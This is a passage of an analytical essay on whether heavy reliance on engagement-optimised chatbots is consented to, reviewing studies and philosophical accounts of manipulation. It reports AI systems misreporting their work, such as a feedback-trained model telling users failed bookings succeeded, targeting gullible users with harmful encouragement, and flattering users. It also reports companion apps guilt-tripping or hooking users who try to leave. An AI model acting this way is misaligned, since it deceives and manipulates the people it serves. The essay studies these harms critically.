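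People predicted their own habits fairly well. They underestimated their future use by only about 4%, and they correctly predicted that a paid break would leave them using the apps less afterwards. But they hardly acted on what they knew. The researchers told the paid group about the payments three weeks ahead. Anyone who took her habits into account would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. The group cut down only about 12% as much as the model predicts for such a person, and may not have cut down at all. The hooked Bridget may have drifted into reliance in much the same way, knowing that habits form but still treating each evening's conversation as a separate matter.

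The participants were volunteers who were not representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic. The 31% figure also depends on the economic model's assumptions, though most of the alternatives that Allcott and colleagues tried gave a larger one. Some of that 31% of use may still have been voluntary, since someone who watches one more video against her better judgement may be choosing voluntarily, like Feinberg's smoker. But the figure is evidence against treating use as approval, because on average these people would have chosen beforehand to spend nearly a third of their logged minutes on something else.

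Milli and colleagues compared use with approval more directly, by asking people about individual tweets. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users preferred the ranked tweets very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking.

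When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, partisan and hostile tweets became rarer, but mainly because users had screened out their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Someone who cares about public debate might dislike that result, but the argument from consent depends only on whether people chose what they saw, regardless of whether they chose well.

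### Chatbots that learn to please

Social media feeds mostly select from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot can adjust its words to the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied where this could lead by training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its developer had already trained it to behave safely, and the ratings came from simulated users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model began to behave badly. For example, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, because the simulated users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned an error.

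In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging them in something harmful. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and it gave everyone else sensible advice. Common tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, often failed to detect the change.

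The users in this study were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They claim only that some minority of real users might plausibly rate replies in this way. But if a product did behave like their model, most of its users could truthfully say they had never seen it do anything wrong. Their experience would not show whether the most dependent users had consented, because the product would behave differently with those users.

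A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a model update after users complained that it validated them too much. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company admitted in its review that it had not treated the problem as a reason to hold back the launch. The complaints are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that people don't welcome all flattery from a chatbot. But these users were objecting to excessive flattery, and a developer that relies on complaints will miss flattery that is too subtle for users to notice.

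In *EUDAIMONIA*, a more recent paper, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an engagement hook as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Bridget's assistant uses a hook when it ends a conversation on a question she feels she ought to answer. Huang and colleagues gave 26 language models 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model then checked the replies against nine rules, one of which forbids hooks.

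The best and worst models were more than 50 percentage points apart on that rule. xAI's Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, did best. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36% of the cases Huang and colleagues checked for one. All of these companies want people to use their models, so the gap suggests that commercial pressure doesn't make hooks inevitable.

Huang and colleagues deliberately picked messages that had led older models to break the rules, so the 36% doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet a hook. The verdicts on hooks were also the least stable of the nine, with 14 of 36 changing when the researchers slightly reworded some messages. No one can tell from a reply why it contains a hook. A model may end on a question because its developer trained it to bring people back, because the people who compared replies liked questions, or because the question was useful.

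### Do people come back because it's good?

One objection is that people mostly return to things because they are worth returning to, as they do with a good dentist. Gripping content can also be good for the reflective self if it is better content, and Kleinberg and colleagues include this case in their model. Suppose that as *p* goes from 0 to 1, *v* rises from 2 to 3, with the other numbers as before. The reflective self then does best when *p* is about 0.68. Sessions average about 12 items there, and her net value is 14.7, compared with 10 when nothing grips her. Up to that point, longer sessions leave the user better off. If the platform raised *p* further, it could stretch the average session to almost 30 items, but her net value would by then fall to zero.

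Social media users may well be nearer the good end of that range. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper on the same experiment, stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. They estimate that overuse costs American social media users roughly $20 billion a year, while estimates of those users' gains from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. About 42% of the participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

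This is a good answer to the claim that engagement optimisation makes people worse off overall. It is a weaker answer on consent, because a benefit to most users does not mean that the 13% consented. The 13% also spend the most extra time on the apps, so a platform that measures engagement in minutes will give their behaviour the most weight.

Another reply is that many AI companies sell subscriptions, while social media platforms sell advertising. If Bridget pays $20 a month, the developer earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing, but it does need her to renew. Deciding whether to renew is more like the reflective self deciding to open the app than the impulsive self continuing to one more item, so a subscription gives the developer a reason to care about her considered judgement.

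That is a real advantage, but many subscriptions renew unless the customer cancels, so Bridget may never make the decision. The most reliable subscriber is someone who would find it hard to stop. A flat fee removes the developer's reason to make her evening conversations longer, but not its reason to let her get out of practice at deciding things herself. Good incentives aren't enough either if the developer measures the wrong thing. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no motive except to make its users happy, but it still serves them badly because it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

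Outsiders can't easily tell what a developer is optimising for. Irvine and colleagues wrote openly in 2023 that engagement and entertainment were the critical things to optimise in a social chatbot. Vecchione and colleagues argue that general-purpose assistants are optimised for engagement too, but their study followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, and users can describe a chatbot without knowing how it was trained. A developer's assurance that it doesn't maximise time spent wouldn't settle the question, because the developer could say this sincerely while training on thumbs-up ratings or treating every return visit as proof that the assistant was useful. To find out whether Bridget's developer had hooked her, one would have to know what data it used to train the reward model and which measurements it used to decide whether to replace the assistant with a new version.

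## What do studies of chatbot users show about dependence, approval and regret?

People outside a company can rarely inspect its training data, but they can study its users. The argument from consent is stronger if people who rely heavily on a chatbot still approve of it later and can stop using it when they want to. It is weaker if they keep using the chatbot after they have stopped liking it, or approve of it only until they find out what it did.

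### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest of these studies comes from a company examining its own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a person less in charge of her own life, in any of three ways:

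- Reality distortion means that she comes to believe something false. In some of the worst cases, Claude assured users that they were right about a conspiracy against them.
- Value judgement distortion means that she makes moral judgements that aren't true to her own values. Typically, a user asked Claude whether her partner was toxic or whether she had behaved badly, and accepted the verdict.
- Action distortion means that she acts against her values. Most often, Claude wrote a complete message to someone in the user's life, and she apparently sent it as it was.

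A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For actions, they rated how much decision-making a user handed over, whether or not the results suited the user. All three Bridgets would therefore score high, including the informed one, because each lets an assistant word her messages to her sister. Sharma and colleagues accept that a person can defer to someone or lose a skill without being disempowered.

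Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, which lowers the average. The 8% matters more than the average for the argument from consent, because a choice to hand over decisions most needs to be voluntary when those decisions are about relationships.

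These percentages count conversations rather than people. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a few users accounted for most of the cases or many users had one each.

Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a test against human raters, its ratings were within one step of theirs more than 95% of the time. The test was lenient, since a rater that called every mild case moderate would pass. The figures are better for comparing topics than for estimating exactly how common anything is. Anthropic also has an interest in the results, and outsiders can't check them against the private transcripts. But the company did publish unflattering findings, and it also published its instructions to the rating model, so a competitor could run the same analysis on its own chatbot.

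In conversations with potential for value judgement distortion, users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely argued with it. A defender of the argument from consent can fairly say that these people got what they requested, but some were in no state to request it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had potential for distortion, and the more often that potential led to apparent harm. If a person asks a chatbot during a breakdown whether to leave her husband, her emotional state would, on Feinberg's account, make her choice less voluntary.

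### Does approval survive the harm?

Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

One explanation is that many people like being told what to think and do, and Sharma and colleagues allow that users may have a robust desire to defer. Another is that people rate a conversation before they see its consequences. Conversations in which something had already gone wrong can help separate these explanations. Sharma and colleagues counted a distortion as actual when, for instance, a user said she had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. In the December sample, they found signs of actual reality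 distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no cases of actual value judgement distortion. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and say so.

Among the rated conversations, approval fell well below average once a person had acted against her values or made a moral judgement that wasn't her own. The drop is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The result therefore can't show how many people who follow Claude's advice later come to disapprove of it.

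Approval stayed above average among users who had come to believe something false, even though some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of those beliefs. Most of them expressed no regret. This is to be expected, since a person who knew that her belief was false would no longer hold it. A factual mistake is the one defect on Feinberg's list that a satisfied user can't report, so her thumbs up is hardly evidence that she consented to being misled.

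People who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners and relatives later said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is very close to Feinberg's idea that a choice may fail to be truly a person's own. Yet these users had asked for the messages, read them and sent them. Many of the messages had led to quarrels or rejection, and people are often tempted to disown decisions that turn out badly. If the same message had won back a user's partner, she might have felt that it expressed her perfectly. As with Arneson's young smokers, later regret shows that a choice was defective only if it points to something wrong when the choice was made.

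Experiments can show whether flattery causes approval, but ratings from ordinary use can't, because people who want flattery may also rate generously. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; later version in *Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared people who had consulted a sycophantic AI model with people who had consulted a non-sycophantic one. In two studies, the first group thought the responses were better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed.

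A possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. If Bridget consults such a model about a quarrel with her sister, she may like the reply because it left her sister out. She would have no complaint if she knew this and wanted an ally, but if she took the reply for a fair assessment, her approval and her plan to ask again are both based on a mistake. People also only said they would return, which is weaker evidence than observing that they did.

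Choosing replies that score highly also doesn't necessarily make a chatbot worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, and used a reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. This neither raised nor lowered the share of replies that took over, although users seemed to prefer such replies.

### Wanting a chatbot and liking it

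Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure a person gets from it, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in some addictions people pursue a thing more as they enjoy it less. If chatbots had this effect, a user's return visits would be weak evidence of whether she was glad to be using one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In the open language model Llama 3.1, they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings, confiding in her and showing an interest in her life. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned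 each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about politics.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as the warm versions lost some of their appeal and the cold ones became more appealing. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

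To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness rose during the month with every version, and slightly faster with the warm ones. By the end, users of the warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

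So wanting and liking diverged, on average, among people who used the warm versions. The evidence about wanting is weaker than the evidence about liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, and people can be sad that something is ending even if they had begun to find it dull. They had also agreed to talk to the AI every weekday, so the researchers never saw anyone decide to come back. The closest measure of behaviour was whether participants chose to spend some extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, but the warm versions as a group got no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

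Kirk and colleagues also grouped individual participants by how their wanting and liking of the AI changed. Both rose for 45% of them and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. But about 25% would have been in each group if chance alone had decided whether each score rose or fell, so the 23% figure doesn't by itself show that nearly a quarter of users were becoming dependent.

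The random assignment gives better evidence. One extra person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Combined with the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm versions showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with cold ones. Warmth seems to make the pattern somewhat more common, but most people who showed it with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was larger when people also discussed personal matters, with one extra case for every 11 people.

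Liking and attachment both peaked with a moderately warm version of the chatbot, and the warmest put people off. When Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that models had been getting warmer and that the typical 2025 model was not far short of that peak.

A month of conversations with the warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimate was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average effect must have been very small. The trial is therefore not evidence that AI companions harm or benefit their users. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. This seems to be because talking about politics helped, since people in the personal group did about as well as 1,506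 others who had talked to the AI only once, though that comparison was not randomised.

Sharma and colleagues mention a trial by Luettgau and others, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but get no lasting benefit to their well-being. However, earlier experiments by the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness. Someone may reasonably choose an hour's relief without expecting it to improve her life, as people do when they watch television.

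### Staying after saying goodbye

De Freitas has also studied what happens when people try to leave. In three chatbot datasets, about 11% to 23% of conversations included an explicit goodbye, and people who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye. A goodbye shows that the user wants to stop, which a log of clicks does not.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six real companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners. In five of the apps, 37% of replies used what they call emotional manipulation, though whether that term fits depends on how one defines manipulation. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or pleaded with the user not to abandon the character. In a few, the character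 grabbed the user by the arm.

The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 57% for Talkie, but only 13.5% for Chai, whose makers had openly trained their chatbot in 2023 to keep people talking. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never used such tactics. An app's replies to a goodbye are evidently a poor guide to how hard its developer works to increase use in other ways.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. Each participant got a randomly chosen reply and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and hardly ever wrote again. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them before they went, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent between three and four messages. The other tactics kept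 them for 42 to 63 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led some people to send a few extra messages telling the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many people were being polite. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a longer one, and it again made people more curious without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

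This is direct evidence that a longer session can have nothing to do with approval. It is less clear that anyone stayed involuntarily, because the participants hadn't decided to leave. The experimenters told them when to say goodbye. The extra time was under two minutes, and people who ask what the "one more thing" is have made a small choice for an obvious reason. The experiments also didn't test whether such moments add up to a habit. They do make the hooked Bridget's story more believable, since her assistant regularly ends on a question, which is a gentler version of the same trick.

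De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a user's goodbye and one of the app's replies, then asked how they would react. The pleading and grabbing replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no such effect, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company could use this tactic, the most effective one, without losing customers over it.

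### People who call themselves dependent

Most of these researchers set their own definition of dependence, but Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked users whether they were dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were. The participants came from a paid survey site and a newsletter for interns, so the proportion can't be generalized to all young adults.

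People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length didn't distinguish the two groups. This fits the earlier suspicion that people can become reliant through many short conversations, and it suggests that developers or regulators who watch only for long sessions would miss them. Some American states now require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours.

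Participants mainly described dependence as having a chatbot do their homework, make their decisions, word their messages and calm them down. One said she needed to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. A programmer had noticed his skills fading as he went from writing code to checking it. Some felt like impostors, unsure whether they still had abilities of their own.

Yet the 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on standard questionnaires about dependence, which borrow heavily from research on addiction. They didn't feel that losing access would be unbearable, and on the whole they didn't agree that they relied on chatbots too much. They were also more enthusiastic about AI than the other participants. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires measure the wrong thing, and they may be right. It may also be that many people can call themselves dependent on chatbots and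 not mind, as someone might say she depends on her car. If so, a critic can't assume that people who say they are dependent regret it.

Several of the comments bear on how voluntary the reliance was. A student said that she knew the chatbot's answers wouldn't help her later and used it to get the work over with. Feinberg would probably class her with the smoker who lights up knowing that it is unreasonable. The programmer mentioned "a pressure in the world to move faster", which made hours of unaided work seem not worthwhile. If everyone he competes with uses an assistant, he will fall behind if he refuses to. This pressure falls short of coercion, but it makes his choice somewhat less free than premise 1 describes.

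Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from the online forum Reddit in which people described being addicted to chatbots. These users had become absorbed in role-play, in an artificial companion, or in endless pursuit of information. They reported symptoms familiar from other addictions, such as neglecting the rest of their lives and relapsing after trying to stop. A chatbot company can also make leaving painful. In 2025 Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

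Relapse is better evidence than heavy use that someone's use is not fully voluntary, because the person has decided to stop and then hasn't. It isn't proof, for the reason Feinberg gave about smokers. Shen and colleagues found these people by searching for words like "addiction" and "hooked", so they can describe such cases but can't show how common they are, though they regard them as relatively rare. Critics they cite doubt that chatbot addiction is a real condition, since few studies have shown that it disrupts people's lives. Shen and colleagues respond by pointing to the posts, which are vivid but come from people who had already decided that they were addicted.

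The attraction, which the researchers call the "AI Genie", is that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. Someone who argues that users consent could accept this description, since getting what one wants is normally a sign that a choice has gone well. It becomes a worry here because the same people wanted to stop.

Studies that measure only the amount of use have trouble telling such people from contented ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI by Fang, Liu and colleagues, followed 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots. According to Milton and colleagues, longer use predicted more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Talking to chatbots may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer, or both. Either way, the correlation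 doesn't show whether anyone would have chosen differently with better information.

### What would show that a choice to rely was defective?

The informed Bridget and the hooked one could both use a chatbot heavily and rate it highly. Asking people whether they are dependent doesn't help much to distinguish the two either, since the informed Bridget would readily say yes.

The findings on false beliefs and acute distress concern defects that Feinberg recognised, but they are about particular conversations, while premise 1 is about a decision to rely on AI over months or years. A woman whose chatbot once misled her about a neighbour may still have had good reasons for using it. To connect the two, a study would have to follow the same people across many conversations and test whether the misleading ones kept them coming back.

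Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests a different defect. A warm chatbot appeals most to new users, and much of its advantage over a colder one wears off within a month. If a user chooses between them on the first day and expects the difference to last, she is mistaken about something that matters to her choice. However, the researchers did not ask participants what they expected. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment predicted their future social media use quite accurately, so chatbot users might not be mistaken either.

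To test this, researchers could recruit people who are about to start using an assistant and tell a randomly chosen half how the developer tuned it, how its appeal tends to change and which skills its users tend to lose. Everyone could set limits in advance, such as ruling out advice about family or work. If the informed half delegated much less to the assistant, the other half had probably been missing a fact that would have changed their decision, which would count against their consent under Feinberg's theory. If both halves delegated the same amount, the claim that ignorance undermines these choices would look much weaker. Ideally the experiment would last a year or more, since four weeks is a short time in which to lose the ability to make one's own decisions.

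Even this design would miss the changed Bridget, who knew what she was doing at every step and by the end would not want to set limits. To detect her, the researchers would have to ask people at the start which decisions they wanted to keep making themselves, and why, and ask them again after a year.

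## When is the influence manipulation, and when is it only a nudge?

A person can know every relevant fact about an assistant and still feel manipulated. Roughly, manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion. This broad definition covers charm, advertising jingles and the sweets beside a supermarket till, yet hardly anyone denies that a shopper who buys the sweets has agreed to pay for them. Bridget's consent is in doubt if the developer of her assistant manipulated her into relying on it, but the argument from consent may still hold if the developer only nudged her, as a canteen does by putting fruit at eye level.

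### A guilt trip at bedtime

Martin, another hypothetical user, tells his AI companion at eleven at night that he is going to bed. It replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and he stays for another twenty minutes. De Freitas and colleagues found that reply in their study of real companion apps.

Philosophers disagree about whether the app manipulated Martin. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think it depends on whether he could see the influence. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, quotes their definition of manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", and adds that the influencer must intend it to be hidden. Someone who argues with Martin gives him reasons to weigh, and someone who threatens him leaves him only one acceptable option. In both cases he knows he is being influenced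 and makes the decision himself. A hidden influence leads him to act for somebody else's reasons while believing they are his own.

By this definition, the guilt trip is probably not manipulation, because it is obvious. Martin can discount the plea as he would one from a clingy friend. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept this result for open guilt trips between people. But Martin may not know that the company earns more when he stays, or that similar lines have kept other users up. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people can be ignorant of how an AI system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is running. They doubt that anyone can say in general which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert.

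The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks hiddenness is too vague to define manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and his co-authors answer that a smoker knows roughly who put the pictures there and why, and that this is enough. The smoker would have a complaint if it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to get smokers drinking instead. By that standard, Martin's app hides something important if he thinks the plea is a quirk of the character when the company is really using it to keep him on the app.

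On Robert Noggle's account, as Graff explains it, a manipulator tries to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards the manipulator himself thinks they should meet. The attempt need not be secret. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should fit the situation. Describing a famine vividly, so that a friend feels as sad as the facts warrant, is therefore not manipulation. But guilt fits only when one has wronged somebody. If the character has no feelings, Martin wrongs nobody by going to bed, and an attempt to make him feel guilty is manipulative however obvious it is. It would be manipulative even if it failed, which matters because De Freitas and colleagues found that guilt did not explain why people kept talking after such messages. But a designer who sincerely believed that the character suffered when users left would be making an honest mistake.

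Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The plea seems to qualify, because it gives Martin nothing to reflect on. But a friend who says "Oh, stay for one more!" gives him nothing to reflect on either, and the definition leaves open how much reflection is sufficient, which is a value judgement.

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks the manipulator's fault is carelessness. A manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her the reasons she has for doing it. He doesn't have to hide anything or want her to make a mistake. Martin may have a good reason to stay up if he is lonely and the conversation is helping. On Klenk's view, the reply would still be manipulative if the company used it only because it keeps people talking. A problem with this view is that much of ordinary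 life is careless in the same way, including most advertising jingles, whose writers rarely care whether they show listeners their reasons for buying the product.

The table applies each account to Martin's guilt trip and to the questions that end the hooked Bridget's evenings.

| Account | An influence is manipulative when | Martin's guilt trip | Bridget's evening question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | the influencer deliberately hides it | Not if he sees what it is for | Yes, if the developer wants her to take it for ordinary helpfulness |
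| Noggle | the influencer tries to make beliefs, desires or emotions worse by his own standards | Yes, because Martin has nothing to feel guilty about | Only if the aim is to make her feel an obligation she doesn't have |
| Sunstein | it doesn't engage reflection enough | Yes | Unclear, since a question may make her think |
| Klenk | the influencer doesn't care whether it shows people their reasons | Yes, if the company uses it only because it works | Yes, if the developer chose it only because it brings people back |

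Most people would agree with Noggle about Martin, since they readily call an obvious guilt trip manipulative. But whether the influence is hidden matters more when judging consent. Martin can recognize the plea as a guilt trip and still decide to stay, whereas Bridget can't make allowances for tuning she doesn't know about.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

These accounts all assume that somebody is trying to influence Martin, but perhaps nobody is. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from text that depicts manipulative behaviour, such as novels. If a developer then trains the model to keep users talking, the training may favour a character who begs, even if nobody at the company has read the begging.

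Graff looks for an intention to manipulate in the company, its employees and its algorithm, and doesn't find it in any of them. Whether a company can have intentions of its own is controversial, and its public statements are poor evidence of its intentions because it controls what it says so carefully. For example, two other philosophers saw a manipulative intention in Google's advice that app makers "consider multiple monetization models". Graff replies that the advice shows only that Google wants to make money, and doesn't mention any particular way of influencing people. The employees can each truthfully say that they never foresaw the result. Graff thinks critics shouldn't rest their case on the algorithm's intentions, because whether software can have intentions is so disputed.

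Graff credits Pepp and others with an alternative test, under which a behaviour manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that kind of influence. Graff applies this to Alice, whose social media feed has made her feel that she goes out too little. If her friend Brandon invites her to a concert that evening, he takes advantage of her mood only by accident, because he would have invited her anyway. If the feed shows her an advertisement for the concert because its algorithm has learned that people in her mood buy tickets, the advertisement meets the condition. The plea to Martin also meets it if training preserved the plea because it kept users talking, but not if the model copied the line from a romance novel and would have produced it whether or not it kept users talking.

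Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction, but objects that people often can't explain why a neural network produced a particular output. That may be too pessimistic about developers, who can compare a model before and after training. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, began to misbehave soon after training on ratings started, which is good evidence that the ratings caused it. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison.

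Carroll and colleagues want criteria that someone could eventually measure. They describe four and don't claim that these add up to a definition:

- A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them would increase its reward in training. Martin's app has one if the developer trained it on session length.
- It has intent if it arrives at the behaviour through something like reasoning or planning about its objective. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. If guilt stopped working on Martin and the app changed to flattery, that would be some evidence of intent.
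- The influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- On one definition of harm that they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Martin would then have to compare his evening with what he would otherwise have done, which may have been to lie awake.

None of the four is easy to use. A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn how, while an untrained one could, with tiny probability, do it by chance. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad, and this becomes political when the changes affect her opinions. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change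 what pupils believe.

Graff prefers to ask what such influence does to people, and leaves open whether to call it manipulation. He thinks online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to negligence. A housing company is at fault if its badly maintained building collapses on the tenants, whatever the company intended. Likewise, whoever exposed people to asbestos did wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer.

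He describes two ways an influence can undermine autonomy. It can get a person to act on something that only looks like a reason, such as the distress of a character that can't feel any. It can also get her to act on real reasons that don't fit her wider plans. For example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. The concert might be a good reason to go out once, but if her feed keeps prompting her to go out when she feels insecure, she'll end up with a social life she never planned and won't learn French.

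One objection to views like this is that people are easily distracted and often fail to act autonomously even without an algorithm. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that an algorithm can look for one person's weak moments in a way that everyday distractions don't. This is plausible, but he mostly offers illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work. His standard is also very broad, and seems to cover many good novels, since they predictably keep some readers up later than they had planned.

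Graff's approach suits the argument from consent better in one way, because a choice can be defective when nobody meant it to be. Feinberg's arsenic eater made the same mistake whether someone switched the jars on purpose or by accident. Looking at incentives and intent, as Carroll and colleagues do, is more useful for finding out where an influence came from and how to remove it. But Graff's approach doesn't defeat the argument from consent, because people can agree to take risks. A company could fairly say that Martin accepted a small risk to his bedtime when he installed the app, provided he knew about the risk.

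### Is some kind of steering unavoidable?

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularized the word "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge predictably steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any options or greatly changing their costs. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) gives the example of an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. More people end up in the plan than if they had to opt in, though everyone has the same options.

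Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". They also required that a nudge take little effort or money to avoid, and Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency and should not manipulate them. The plea to Martin might meet some of these conditions, since he can close the app and the message is plainly meant to keep him there. But by his own judgement he would have been better off asleep. A reminder he had set himself for half past ten would meet all of them.

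Koralus examines Sunstein's main reply to people who object to all nudging, which is that nobody can avoid it. An employer, for example, has to make enrolment the default, make non-enrolment the default, or force everyone to choose. The first two options steer people, and the third makes them fill in a form when they may have better things to do. The wording of the form might also influence their choice.

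Koralus doubts that this proves much. People make many choices about the same way however the options are worded, and some framing effects shrink with experience. He also thinks Sunstein stretches "choice architecture", the arrangement of options around a choice, too far by including hills and sunny days. Old towns have a layout even where no planner drew it, and he compares calling such things architecture to calling the Amazon rainforest garden design.

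Both of them are partly right. A chatbot's reply has to end somehow, whether on a full stop, an offer or a question, and each ending may make the user slightly more or less likely to answer. But a developer doesn't have to choose the ending by measuring which one brings the most people back. Bridget is objecting to how the developer chose the questions that end her evenings, not asking for replies that have no influence on her.

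### Nudges that adapt to one person

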